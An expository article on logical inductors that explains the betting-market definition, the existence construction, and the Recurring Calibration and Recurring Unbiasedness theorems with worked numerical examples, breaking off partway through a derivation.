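# Calibration and unbiasedness of logical inductors on unpredictable sequences

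## Logical inductors and the market that defines them

A logical inductor is a computable procedure that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal mathematical language and revises those probabilities day by day, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit from them at limited risk. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the idea and proved that such procedures exist. The paper is about logical uncertainty, the problem of how to hold degrees of belief about mathematical statements that one has neither proved nor refuted.

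Their definition implies results about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and the frequency of truth. About 80% of the sentences that a calibrated forecaster rates at 80% are true. Logical inductors have properties of this sort even on sentences whose truth values look random, such as claims about very distant digits of π. These properties all follow from the single condition about betting, so its exact wording matters a good deal.

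### Why the usual laws of probability are too strict

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of π would sensibly give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7. This violates the laws of probability, which require that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, the claim is a theorem, so every sentence implies it, including "1+1=2". Since "1+1=2" has probability 1, the claim must also have probability 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applies to the negation, so the claim must have probability 0. A person therefore has to know the digit already to obey these laws.

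Garrabrant and colleagues trace this observation back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a 2016 post on the blog *The n-Category Café*, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan explains that coherent probabilities give equivalent sentences the same number. All theorems of a theory are equivalent given its axioms, so every theorem gets probability 1, however hard its proof is.

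Mathematicians still hold intermediate probabilities. Before any trial division, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, by the prime number theorem. For a number near 10^100, that is roughly 1 in 230. The number is either prime or not, and no randomness is involved. *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the uncertainty as being about computations. Calculating more reduces it, but observing more of the world does not.

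Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made the classical argument for the laws of probability, which is that a person whose probabilities break them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this standard is implausibly severe for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. A bookie who has computed the digit and found a 7 can pay 10 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar. Ian Hacking and some other earlier authors proposed enforcing Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only after someone has proved that A implies B. That leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is the period of interest.

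*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a remedy that keeps the bookie but narrows what counts as beating the reasoner. The probabilities fail only if an efficient algorithm can produce a betting strategy that makes unlimited profit from limited risk, so a single lucky or well-informed bet does not count against them.

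### Sentences, proofs and prices

The definition uses a formal language and a background theory, such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A sentence is a well-formed statement in the language. It is decidable if the theory proves or refutes it. For example, every claim about a particular digit of π is decidable, since a long enough calculation settles it.

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, $D_1 \subseteq D_2 \subseteq D_3 \subseteq \dots$, where $D_n$ contains the sentences proved by day n. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. In both cases the sets grow slowly, and good probabilities should become accurate on a sentence before its proof appears.

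Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds to represent what the list leaves open. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and follows the logical rules for "and", "or" and "not", so that it never makes a sentence and its negation both true. Plausible worlds can be mathematically impossible. Until the list settles the 87,653rd digit of π, some plausible worlds have a 7 in that place and others do not, although arithmetic permits only one answer. These differing worlds represent a reasoner who has not yet calculated the digit. Truth tables are enough to check a finite part of a world against $D_n$.

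A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. The list for day n gives every sentence φ a rational price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, and the market buys and sells any number of shares at the posted price. A price of 0.75 can therefore be read as a probability of 75%. This reading is justified because the prices of a logical inductor approach a coherent probability distribution as n grows.

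Garrabrant and colleagues suggest picturing the market as a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. This separates what a reasoner already believes from what the reasoner could work out. Most people know at once that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true. With a string of fourteen or fifteen ones they have to count, and until they do, some other number belongs in the cell.

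### Traders

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n names some sentences and says how many shares of each to buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including that day. In symbols it has the form

$$T_n = \xi_1\,(\phi_1 - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_1)) + \dots + \xi_k\,(\phi_k - \mathbb{P}_n(\phi_k)),$$

where $\xi_i$ is the number of shares of $\phi_i$ and a negative number means a sale. Each bracket stands for one share bought at the going price. Suppose a trader buys 3 shares of φ at 40 cents and sells 2 shares of ψ at 30 cents. The purchase costs 1.20 dollars and the sale brings in 60 cents, so the trader has paid 60 cents and holds −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. At the market's own prices every such trade has a value of exactly zero. A trader makes money only if the prices turn out to have been wrong.

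The share numbers $\xi_i$ may depend on prices, but only through formulas that combine prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking a maximum, and a form of division that never divides by zero. Even a simple formula of this kind can exploit inconsistent prices. In one of the paper's examples, a trader compares φ with its double negation ¬¬φ, which is true in exactly the same plausible worlds. If φ costs 40 cents and ¬¬φ costs 46 cents, the trader buys 0.06 shares of φ and sells 0.06 shares of ¬¬φ. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps the price difference on 0.06 shares, about a third of a cent, at no risk. If the gap persists, the trader can repeat this every day.

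A trader is efficiently computable if some algorithm writes out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so the time allowed grows from day to day, but not exponentially. Polynomial time is a convenient choice, and other limits would also work. A stricter limit, such as time proportional to n², would admit fewer traders. The resulting markets would take less computation, but their prices would capture fewer patterns.

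### Exploitation, and a worked example

On any day a trader has some cash, or a debt, and a stock of shares. In a given world the shares have definite values, so the trader has a definite net worth there. Its plausible net worths on day n are the values it has in the worlds that are plausible on day n. A trader exploits the market if the set of all its plausible net worths, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not bounded above:

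$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \,\right\}.$$

Here $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$ is the whole sequence of price lists and $\mathbb{W}$ is a world, which values each share at 1 or 0.

In the paper's example, a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader buys one share each day. Let t be the day the deductive process first lists "1+1=2", say day 100. Before that day, "1+1=2" is false in some plausible worlds because nothing on the list has ruled them out, and the shares are worthless in those worlds.

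| Day | Shares held | Paid so far (dollars) | Net worth if "1+1=2" is true | Net worth if "1+1=2" is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 50 | 50 | 25.00 | +25.00 | −25.00 |
| 99 | 99 | 49.50 | +49.50 | −49.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.00 | +50.00 | no longer plausible |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500.00 | +500.00 | no longer plausible |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000.00 | +5,000.00 | no longer plausible |

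Through day 99, the trader's worst-case net worth falls by 50 cents a day. On day 100 the proof rules out every world in which the shares are worthless, and from then on the trader's only plausible net worth on day n is n/2 dollars. Its lowest plausible net worth over all days is −(t−1)/2, here −49.50 dollars, and its highest grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. This holds however large t is, as long as the proof eventually arrives.

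Both halves of the definition are necessary. Suppose the same trader buys one share a day, at 50 cents, of a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes. Its best plausible net worth still rises without limit, but its worst falls without limit, because no proof ever rules out the worlds where the sentence is false. The trader is only gambling with ever larger stakes, so it does not exploit the market.

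The definition also counts profits on sentences that are never proved individually. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. The trader has gained at least 5 dollars, even though the theory never settles which sentence is true. If the trader can repeat the purchase at those prices forever, it exploits the market.

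### The criterion

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a given deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. A logical inductor is a market that satisfies this criterion.

A logical inductor can lose money to a trader, but not without limit. In the example above, it could leave "1+1=2" at 50 cents for a long time before raising the price. After the proof, each share a trader buys earns $1 minus that day's price, and the sum of these daily gains over all future days must be finite.

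Most proofs about logical inductors use this directly. The prover supposes that the prices go wrong in a particular way infinitely often, describes an efficient trader that would profit each time, checks that its risk is limited, and concludes that the prices cannot go wrong in that way. Yuan outlines the argument for π. If the prices for claims about later and later digits stayed away from 10%, a bookie could keep betting on those digits and make money again and again. In nearly every case, the hard part is keeping the trader's risk bounded while it waits for outcomes.

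Garrabrant and colleagues argue for their criterion indirectly. They collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty, and designed their criterion and algorithm to secure two of them: that the probabilities be computable and that nobody be able to run a Dutch book against them in practice. Ten more followed, including calibration and the learning of statistical patterns. One of the other five, that belief in a universal statement should approach certainty as the reasoner sees all its instances, is incompatible with the combination of computability and coherence in the limit. Two more fail because the algorithm does not run efficiently and cannot direct its effort to the questions that matter for a decision. They consider it unclear whether the last two hold. They therefore claim, it seems rightly, that the criterion captures "a portion"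 of good reasoning about logic.

### Why traders must react continuously

The number of shares a trading strategy buys or sells must be a continuous function of the prices. Without this requirement, there would be no logical inductors for theories strong enough to describe their own markets.

The trouble comes from self-reference. In any theory that can describe computations, Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence χ that is true if and only if its own price on a certain day is below 50 cents. If the market sets that price at 30 cents, χ is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 70 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false, and anyone who sells a share keeps the whole price. A trader with a sharp switch, which buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, therefore gains at least 50 cents at every possible price. There is one such sentence for each day,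 so a trader could bet on them one at a time, wait for each bet to settle, and exploit any market.

A continuous trader cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling as the price changes. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and buy (0.50 − price)/0.01 shares in between, where a negative number means a sale. If the market sets the price at exactly 50 cents, χ is false, but the trader gains nothing because it makes no trade. Any continuous rule that buys at one price and sells at another must likewise make no trade, and so gain nothing, at some price between the two.

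Continuity means in effect that traders see prices with only finite precision. The price range over which a trade changes smoothly can be as narrow as one likes, a hundredth of a cent or less, so the requirement restricts traders very little. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if the nth paradoxical sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below p, then those prices converge to p. They get so close to p that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side of p they will fall on.

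### How to build one

The main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is that for any deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion. The proof constructs this market by pooling the traders that might exploit it. A computer can list all efficient traders by listing programs together with polynomial time limits and replacing any program that exceeds its limit with one that makes no trade. For each trader k on the list and each whole number b, the construction scales down the trader's orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars in a plausible world. It then adds all these budgeted traders into one pool, with weight $2^{-k-b}$ for trader k on budget b. The weights limit the pool's total possible loss to 2 dollars, while a fixed proportion of each member's winnings still reaches the pool. If trader 3 on a budget of 5 dollars made a million dollars, the pool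 would receive 1/256 of it, about 3,900 dollars, less at most 2 dollars for the others' losses. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the pool does too. The construction then sets each day's prices so that the pool cannot gain much. Suppose an adjustment raises the price of every sentence the pool wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell, within the limits of 0 and 1. Because the pool's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this adjustment leaves unchanged. At those prices the pool buys only at a full dollar and sells only at zero, so it cannot profit. A search through rational prices finds a set close enough that the pool gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day n in any world, hence less than 1 dollar over all time. The pool therefore does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient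 trader.

The pool is computable but not efficient, as Oscar Cunningham notes in a comment on Yuan's post, and the algorithm searches for prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The theorems about logical inductors describe their long-run behavior, and there is no computable bound for all theorems on how long that behavior takes to appear.

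### Diagonal prices and truth values

Calibration concerns many sentences at once, so the theorems about it deal with sequences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \phi_3, \dots$ that an algorithm can write down efficiently. Writing a sentence down is often far easier than determining whether it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues often use the example where $\phi_n$ is the claim that the Ack(n,n)th decimal digit of π is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which is computable but grows so fast that Ack(4,4) is already too large to write out in full. This puts the digit out of reach even though $\phi_n$ itself is short.

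For such a sequence, the relevant price is the diagonal price $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$, the price of the nth sentence on day n. In the spreadsheet picture, with the sentences of the sequence as rows, these prices are the cells on the main diagonal. Long after day n, when the deductive process has settled $\phi_n$, its price will approach 0 or 1, which shows only that the market has incorporated the proofs. The diagonal price is usually set much earlier, without a proof or disproof of $\phi_n$ to rely on.

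*Logical Induction* describes the choice of the diagonal as somewhat arbitrary, but it makes little difference. If an algorithm can write one sentence a day, another can write two a day, or n² by day n, and the theorems also apply to those faster sequences.

The truth indicator $\mathrm{Thm}_\Gamma(\phi)$ is 1 if the background theory Γ proves φ and 0 otherwise. For a decidable sentence, 0 means that Γ refutes it, so the indicator is the sentence's truth value according to Γ. The calibration theorems cover only decidable sentences because 0 for an undecidable sentence would mean only that no proof exists.

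Finally, $x_n \approx_n y_n$ means that $x_n - y_n$ tends to 0 as n grows. Neither sequence has to converge by itself, and the notation does not specify how large n must be before the two are close.

The simplest theorem, called provability induction, is that if every $\phi_n$ is a theorem, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \approx_n 1$. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once, and let $\phi_n$ be the claim that it outputs one of these values on input n. A full run of the program proves each claim, but the run may take vastly longer than n days. The diagonal prices $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)$ still approach 1. If they fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share below that price, wait for the run to finish, make at least 5 cents, and start again. Its profits would grow without limit, and it would never have more than a dollar at stake.

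In that example the diagonal prices match the truth values, $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) \approx_n \mathrm{Thm}_\Gamma(\phi_n)$, because the truth values follow a pattern that an efficient algorithm can generate. The Ackermann digits of π presumably follow no such pattern. A price of 10 cents on the claim that one of these digits is a 7 differs from the truth value by 0.1 when the digit is not a 7 and by 0.9 when it is, and we cannot tell from any single digit that 10 cents was the wrong price.

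## What calibration means for probabilities of mathematical sentences

Suppose a market sells contracts on a million far-off digits of π, each costing 10 cents and paying $1 if its digit is a 7, and 300,000 of the digits turn out to be 7s. Each price may have seemed reasonable when it was set, and no single digit could show otherwise, but as a group the prices were much too low. A calibrated forecaster avoids such mismatches between price and frequency.

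When cases come at random from a population, this idea has an exact form. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, call a forecaster perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p(x) = v\,] = v$$

for every value v that it ever states. Here x is a case, p(x) is the forecast for it, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Their survey also explains why the property is useful. Say that carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1, and going without one in the rain costs 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain would carry the umbrella whenever that chance was at least 10%. The same rule is still the best one for someone who has only a calibrated forecast to go on, so that person can take the stated number at face value.

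Mathematical sentences come in a fixed order, not as random draws from a population, and each one is either true or false. We can compute only a running frequency, the share of true sentences among those the forecaster has assigned probability p so far. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, interpret weather forecasts the same way: on days with a forecast of p, the frequency of rain should be close to p in the long run. But a running frequency depends on the order of the sentences and may never converge.

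### Sentences that are true or false in blocks

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the trouble with a sequence they call "clusters". Its first sentence is true if the Ack(1,1)th digit of π is even. The next 10 sentences are all true if the Ack(2,2)th digit is even and all false if it is odd. The next 100 depend in the same way on the Ack(3,3)th digit and the next 1,000 on the Ack(4,4)th, and every later block is again ten times as long as the one before. A forecaster who cannot work out a digit should give each sentence in its block a probability of 50%. (The first three digits are easy to look up, but the example works best if we treat them all as out of reach.)

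Suppose the digits come out alternately even and odd, starting with even.

| Block | Sentences in the block | Truth value | Sentences so far | True so far | Frequency of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | false | 11 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 100 | true | 111 | 101 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1,000 | false | 1,111 | 101 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 10,000 | true | 11,111 | 10,101 | 0.91 |

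The right probability was 50% throughout, but the forecaster looks far too cautious after three blocks, when 101 of the 111 sentences it rated at 50% are true. After a fourth block, the figure is 101 out of 1,111, and it looks far too confident.

The strict alternation does not matter much. The latest complete block always contains more than nine tenths of all the sentences so far, so the frequency is above 0.9 after any true block and below 0.1 after any false one. The frequency can converge only if all the blocks from some point on have the same truth value, and that would not happen with unpredictable digits.

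*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) had described the same problem with coins. A forecaster predicts the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and learns how a coin landed only after finishing the predictions for it. The best forecast is always 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per prediction. A gambler who is always certain of heads has an expected squared error of 0.5. But after finishing the predictions for a coin that landed heads, the gambler's average error over all predictions so far is at most 0.1, compared with 0.25 for the best forecaster. The gambler is therefore ahead about half of the time.

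Weighting day n in proportion to 1/n, so that later days count for less, removes the gambler's advantage only for this pattern of block lengths, where it makes all the blocks of coins weigh roughly the same. If the kth coin comes up for prediction $10^{10^k}$ times instead, each block again weighs about ten times as much as the one before, and the swings return. Their remedy is to compare forecasters only on predictions spaced so far apart that each outcome is known before the next prediction. With the coins, that means at most one prediction per coin.

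### Why conditional probabilities do not help

A natural way to correct for the blocks would be to check conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each sentence given the truth values of all earlier ones. Once the 12th sentence of clusters is known to be true, the 13th to the 111th are certain. Of a good forecaster's first 1,111 conditional probabilities, only four would be 50%, one at the start of each block, and the other 1,107 would be close to 0 or 1, so the long blocks would no longer distort the record.

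Garrabrant and colleagues reject this approach, mainly because people need the unconditional probability. On day 50 the digit behind the third block is still unknown, so nobody can use a probability that takes the 12th sentence as given.

In principle, one could recover the unconditional probability of the $n$th sentence by averaging over every possible pattern of truth values for the earlier sentences. There are $2^{n-1}$ such patterns, which is about a million for the 21st sentence and more than $10^{30}$ for the 101st. With so many terms, small errors can add up and make the result useless.

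The conditional probabilities may also be unreasonable. If 20 sentences behave like fair coin tosses, each pattern of truth values for them has a probability of about one in a million. The conditional probability of the next sentence given a pattern is the probability of the pattern and the sentence together, divided by the probability of the pattern alone. The numerator should be about 0.0000005 and the denominator about 0.000001, so an error of up to 0.0000005 in the numerator can move the ratio anywhere from 0 to 1. A logical inductor's errors shrink over time, but so do the probabilities of the patterns, and the errors are not guaranteed to shrink faster.

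Garrabrant and colleagues therefore keep to unconditional prices and look for conditions under which these are still calibrated. One condition, which their calibration theorem uses, is that the frequency of truth converges. Another is that outcomes become known in time.

### Deciding which sentences count as "80%"

Grouping sentences by exact price works poorly, because a market may never set the same price twice. Each class has to cover a range of prices, such as 75 to 85 cents, but if the ranges have sharp edges, a tiny change in prices can greatly change the measured calibration. Gopalan and Hu want a measure that does not change wildly when a forecast moves from 60% to 59.999%, and sharp ranges fail this test. For example, if 1,000 sentences are all priced at 50 cents and half of them are true, the prices are perfectly calibrated. If the price of every true sentence then falls by a tenth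 of a cent and the price of every false one rises by a tenth of a cent, the class just below 50 cents contains only true sentences and the class just above it only false ones.

Traders could not use sharp edges anyway, because their orders must vary continuously with prices. Garrabrant and colleagues use a continuous threshold indicator instead, which rises from 0 to 1 over a short interval of width δ:

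$$\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(x > y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \le y,\\ (x-y)/\delta & \text{if } y < x \le y+\delta,\\ 1 & \text{if } x > y+\delta. \end{cases}$$

The indicator for x < y is defined symmetrically, and $\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(a < x < b)$ is the smaller of the values for x > a and x < b. A price outside the range has weight 0, and a price inside it has weight 1 unless it lies within δ of an endpoint.

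Take a range from 0.75 to 0.85 with δ = 0.01, and six sentences with these prices:

| Price | Weight | Truth value | Weight on true sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 1.0 | true | 1.0 |
| 0.752 | 0.2 | false | 0 |
| 0.600 | 0 | true | 0 |
| 0.845 | 0.5 | true | 0.5 |
| 0.780 | 1.0 | false | 0 |
| 0.820 | 1.0 | true | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **3.7** | | **2.5** |

The weighted frequency of truth in this class is 2.5/3.7, or about 0.68. The sentence priced at 75.2 cents has a weight of 0.2. If its price fell to 74.9 cents, its weight would drop to 0, whereas with a sharp cutoff it would have dropped from 1 to 0.

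### The calibration theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues call their result Recurring Calibration. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ be an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences, let a and b be rational numbers, and let $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ be an efficiently computable sequence of positive rational numbers. Write $w_i = \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_i}(a < \mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i) < b)$ for the weight of the ith sentence, and suppose that these weights have an infinite sum. Consider the weighted frequency of truth up to day n,

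$$F_n = \frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i \cdot \mathrm{Thm}_\Gamma(\phi_i)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i}.$$

If the sequence $F_1, F_2, \dots$ converges, it converges to a point in [a, b]. If it diverges, it has a limit point in [a, b], a value that the sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often.

The infinite sum means that the market keeps pricing sentences in this range forever. Without that condition, the class might contain only a few early sentences that the market priced badly and never had a chance to correct. The widths $\delta_i$ may shrink from day to day, so the edges of the class can become arbitrarily steep. The theorem follows from a more general one about bias.

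If a logical inductor prices infinitely many sentences of a sequence between 79 and 81 cents, and the frequency of truth among them converges, then its limit is from 79% to 81%. If all the diagonal prices approach 80 cents, the frequency can converge only to 80%, because the theorem holds for every interval around 0.8, however narrow. Provability induction ensures that the prices reflect a real pattern of theorems. This half of Recurring Calibration ensures the converse, which Garrabrant and colleagues describe by saying that the market "isn't seeing shadows": a pattern in the prices is real.

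The other half is much weaker, as the example of clusters shows. Suppose the market prices these sentences close to 50 cents, as it does if the digits are unpredictable, and take the interval from 0.49 to 0.51. With alternating blocks, the running frequency equals exactly one half once in each block, on days 20, 202, 2,020, 20,202 and so on. So 0.5 is a limit point and the theorem holds. But the fifth block lasts 10,000 days, and the frequency lies between 0.49 and 0.51 on only 81 of them.

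Even here, the theorem excludes a frequency that eventually stays on one side of the interval by some fixed margin. As the total weight grows, each new sentence moves the frequency by less and less, so a frequency that swings forever between 0.09 and 0.91 has to pass through the interval on the way. A market would violate the theorem if the frequency of truth among its "50%" sentences stayed at or above 60% from some day on, but not if that frequency kept crossing 50% forever.

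Such swings are possible because outcomes arrive after a delay. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies the same indicator to an idealized predictor of binary sequences that sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Every limit point of the weighted frequency then lies in [a, b], so the frequency cannot keep swinging out of the interval. On clusters, a good forecaster with such prompt feedback would know a whole block's truth value after its first sentence.

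### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still make bad forecasts. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a forecaster can cheat by adding sentences it is sure of to a class with too few truths. Suppose only 50 of the 100 sentences it has rated at 80% are true. If it now rates 150 obvious theorems at 80% as well, even though it is sure of them, the class contains 200 truths among 250 sentences, which is exactly 80%.

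People feel this temptation too. Minding Our Way's *Calibration tools & perverse incentives* describes, in part, its author's own temptation to record a claim he thinks more than 90% likely in the 80% class when that class is doing badly. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) explains that, more generally, calibration measures can reward a forecaster for cancelling past errors with deliberate new ones.

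A logical inductor could not keep padding a class in this way with theorems that an efficient algorithm can list, because provability induction requires their prices to approach a dollar. This guarantee follows from the ban on exploitation, and calibration alone does not imply it.

A forecaster can be calibrated just as easily by using only the base rate, the overall frequency of truth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. If it rains on 30% of the days, this person is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. In mathematics, let the nth sentence be the claim that a sum of n ones is even. The claims are alternately false and true, so a price of 50 cents on each is calibrated, even though checking whether n is even would show which claims are true.

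Foster and Hart measure what such forecasts lack. Their calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. Their refinement score is the average variance of the weather among days with the same forecast, so it is low when the forecaster sorts the days into uniform groups. The two add up to the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. For all three scores, lower is better. With rain on every second day, three forecasters compare as follows in the long run:

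| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster in the middle row is badly calibrated, because it rains every time the forecast is 75%. Its forecasts are still much closer to the weather than those of the calibrated forecaster below it, and anyone who noticed the pattern could correct them immediately. Relabeling can't improve a forecast of 50% every day, because that forecast doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

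Constant forecasts can look better calibrated than honest ones. Suppose 1,000 coins, each with a different slight bias, are flipped once, and a forecaster who knows the biases states them. Each forecast occurs only once, so the frequency of heads among flips with that forecast is 0 or 1, about 50 percentage points away from the forecast. For someone who says 50% every time, all the flips share one forecast, which is typically within a point or two of the frequency of heads. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), stating the base rate gives a lower error than telling the truth under every previously known calibration measure.

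Calibration also concerns only the average over each class. Gopalan and Hu describe a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated for the population as a whole but not for patients with a certain medical history. A market's 80% class could have a similar fault. Suppose half of its sentences belong to a recognizable family that is always true, and the other half to a family that is true 60% of the time. The class would be 80% true, but a trader who could tell the families apart would gain an average of 20 cents a share by buying the first and selling the second. For this reason, Garrabrant and colleagues also want prices to have no predictable bias that an efficient method could detect.

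## Unbiasedness on every subsequence that can be picked out efficiently

The 80% class just described is calibrated only because the errors on its two families cancel. To find such errors, we have to check each family separately, and more generally any subsequence that someone could pick out before the outcomes arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that on every subsequence an efficient method can pick out, a logical inductor's average error comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

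### Weightings and bias

*Logical Induction* uses weights to pick out subsequences. A *divergent weighting* is a sequence $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each day, whose sum is infinite. If every weight is 0 or 1, the days with weight 1 form an ordinary infinite subsequence. A day with a weight such as 0.3 belongs partly to the subsequence.

As in the calibration theorem, the weights must sum to infinity so that a few early days can't decide the result. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., the first three sentences would carry seven eighths of the total weight. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... also shrink towards zero, but their sum passes 14 by day one million and grows without bound, so they form a divergent weighting.

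The *bias* of the market up to day n is the weighted average of price minus truth value:

$$\mathrm{Bias}_n = \frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i \cdot (\mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i) - \mathrm{Thm}_\Gamma(\phi_i))}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i}.$$

The bias is positive when the prices were too high on average and negative when they were too low. An example with six sentences is enough to show how much the result depends on the weighting.

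| Day | Price | Truth value | Price minus truth value | Weight, all days | Weight, every third day | Weight, price above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | false | +0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.60 | true | −0.40 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.70 | false | +0.70 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | true | −0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | true | −0.20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.20 | false | +0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
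| **Bias** | | | | **0** | **+0.45** | **+0.03** |

Over all six days the errors cancel exactly, but on every third day the price was 45 cents too high on average. Only two sentences fall on those days, so this could easily be chance. If the pattern continued forever, a trader could sell a share every third day and gain an average of 45 cents per sale.

No market could be unbiased on every subsequence, because one of them consists of exactly the true sentences. The theorem therefore covers only *market-generable* weightings. A weighting is market-generable if an efficient algorithm can write, for each n, a formula for $w_n$ that uses only rational numbers and prices up to day n, combined by the continuous operations that traders may use. For "all days" the formula is the constant 1. For "every third day" it is 1 if 3 divides n and 0 otherwise. For "price above 0.5" it is $\mathrm{Ind}_{0.01}(\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n)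 > 0.5)$, which rises from 0 at a price of 0.5 to 1 at a price of 0.51. Other formulas could compare today's price with yesterday's, or the price of $\phi_n$ with that of a related sentence. The algorithm may also search the list of proved sentences and write what it finds into the formula as a constant, so the weights can depend on outcomes that it has already had time to check.

The algorithm has to write the formula quickly but doesn't have to evaluate it, which could take much longer because there is no limit on the time a market takes to compute its prices. Traders' orders are formulas of the same kind, so an efficient trader can place the order "buy $w_n$ shares of $\phi_n$" whenever the weighting is market-generable.

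### Recurring Unbiasedness

The following theorem is called Recurring Unbiasedness. Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ be an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences, and let $w$ be any market-generable divergent weighting. Then 0 is a limit point of the sequence $\mathrm{Bias}_1, \mathrm{Bias}_2, \dots$, so if the bias converges, it converges to 0.

This rules out the two cancelling errors in the 80% class if an efficient algorithm can recognize the families. A weighting that selects the family of true sentences would have a bias near −0.20 from some day on, so 0 could not be a limit point. It also rules out the forecaster who gives a probability of 50% to every claim that a sum of n ones is even, because that forecaster's bias on the even values of n is always −0.50.

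According to Garrabrant and colleagues' summary of the theorem, the market is unbiased on every market-generable subsequence where the frequency of truth converges. The formal statement is slightly narrower. The bias is the average price minus the frequency of truth, so if the frequency converged while the average price kept oscillating, the bias would oscillate too, and the theorem alone would guarantee only that zero is a limit point of the bias. This hardly matters when the subsequence includes only sentences with prices in a narrow range, because the average price must stay in that range.

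### Deriving the calibration theorem

Recurring Calibration follows from Recurring Unbiasedness if the weights depend on the price. For a class of prices between a and b, let

$$w_i = \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_i}(a < \mathbb{P}_i(\phi_i) < b).$$

This weighting is market-generable, because the indicator needs only subtraction, multiplication by the constant $1/\delta_i$, maxima and minima. By assumption the weights have an infinite sum. Write $A_n$ for the weighted average price up to day n and $F_n$ for the weighted frequency of truth. Then

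$$F_n = A_n - \mathrm{Bias}_n.$$

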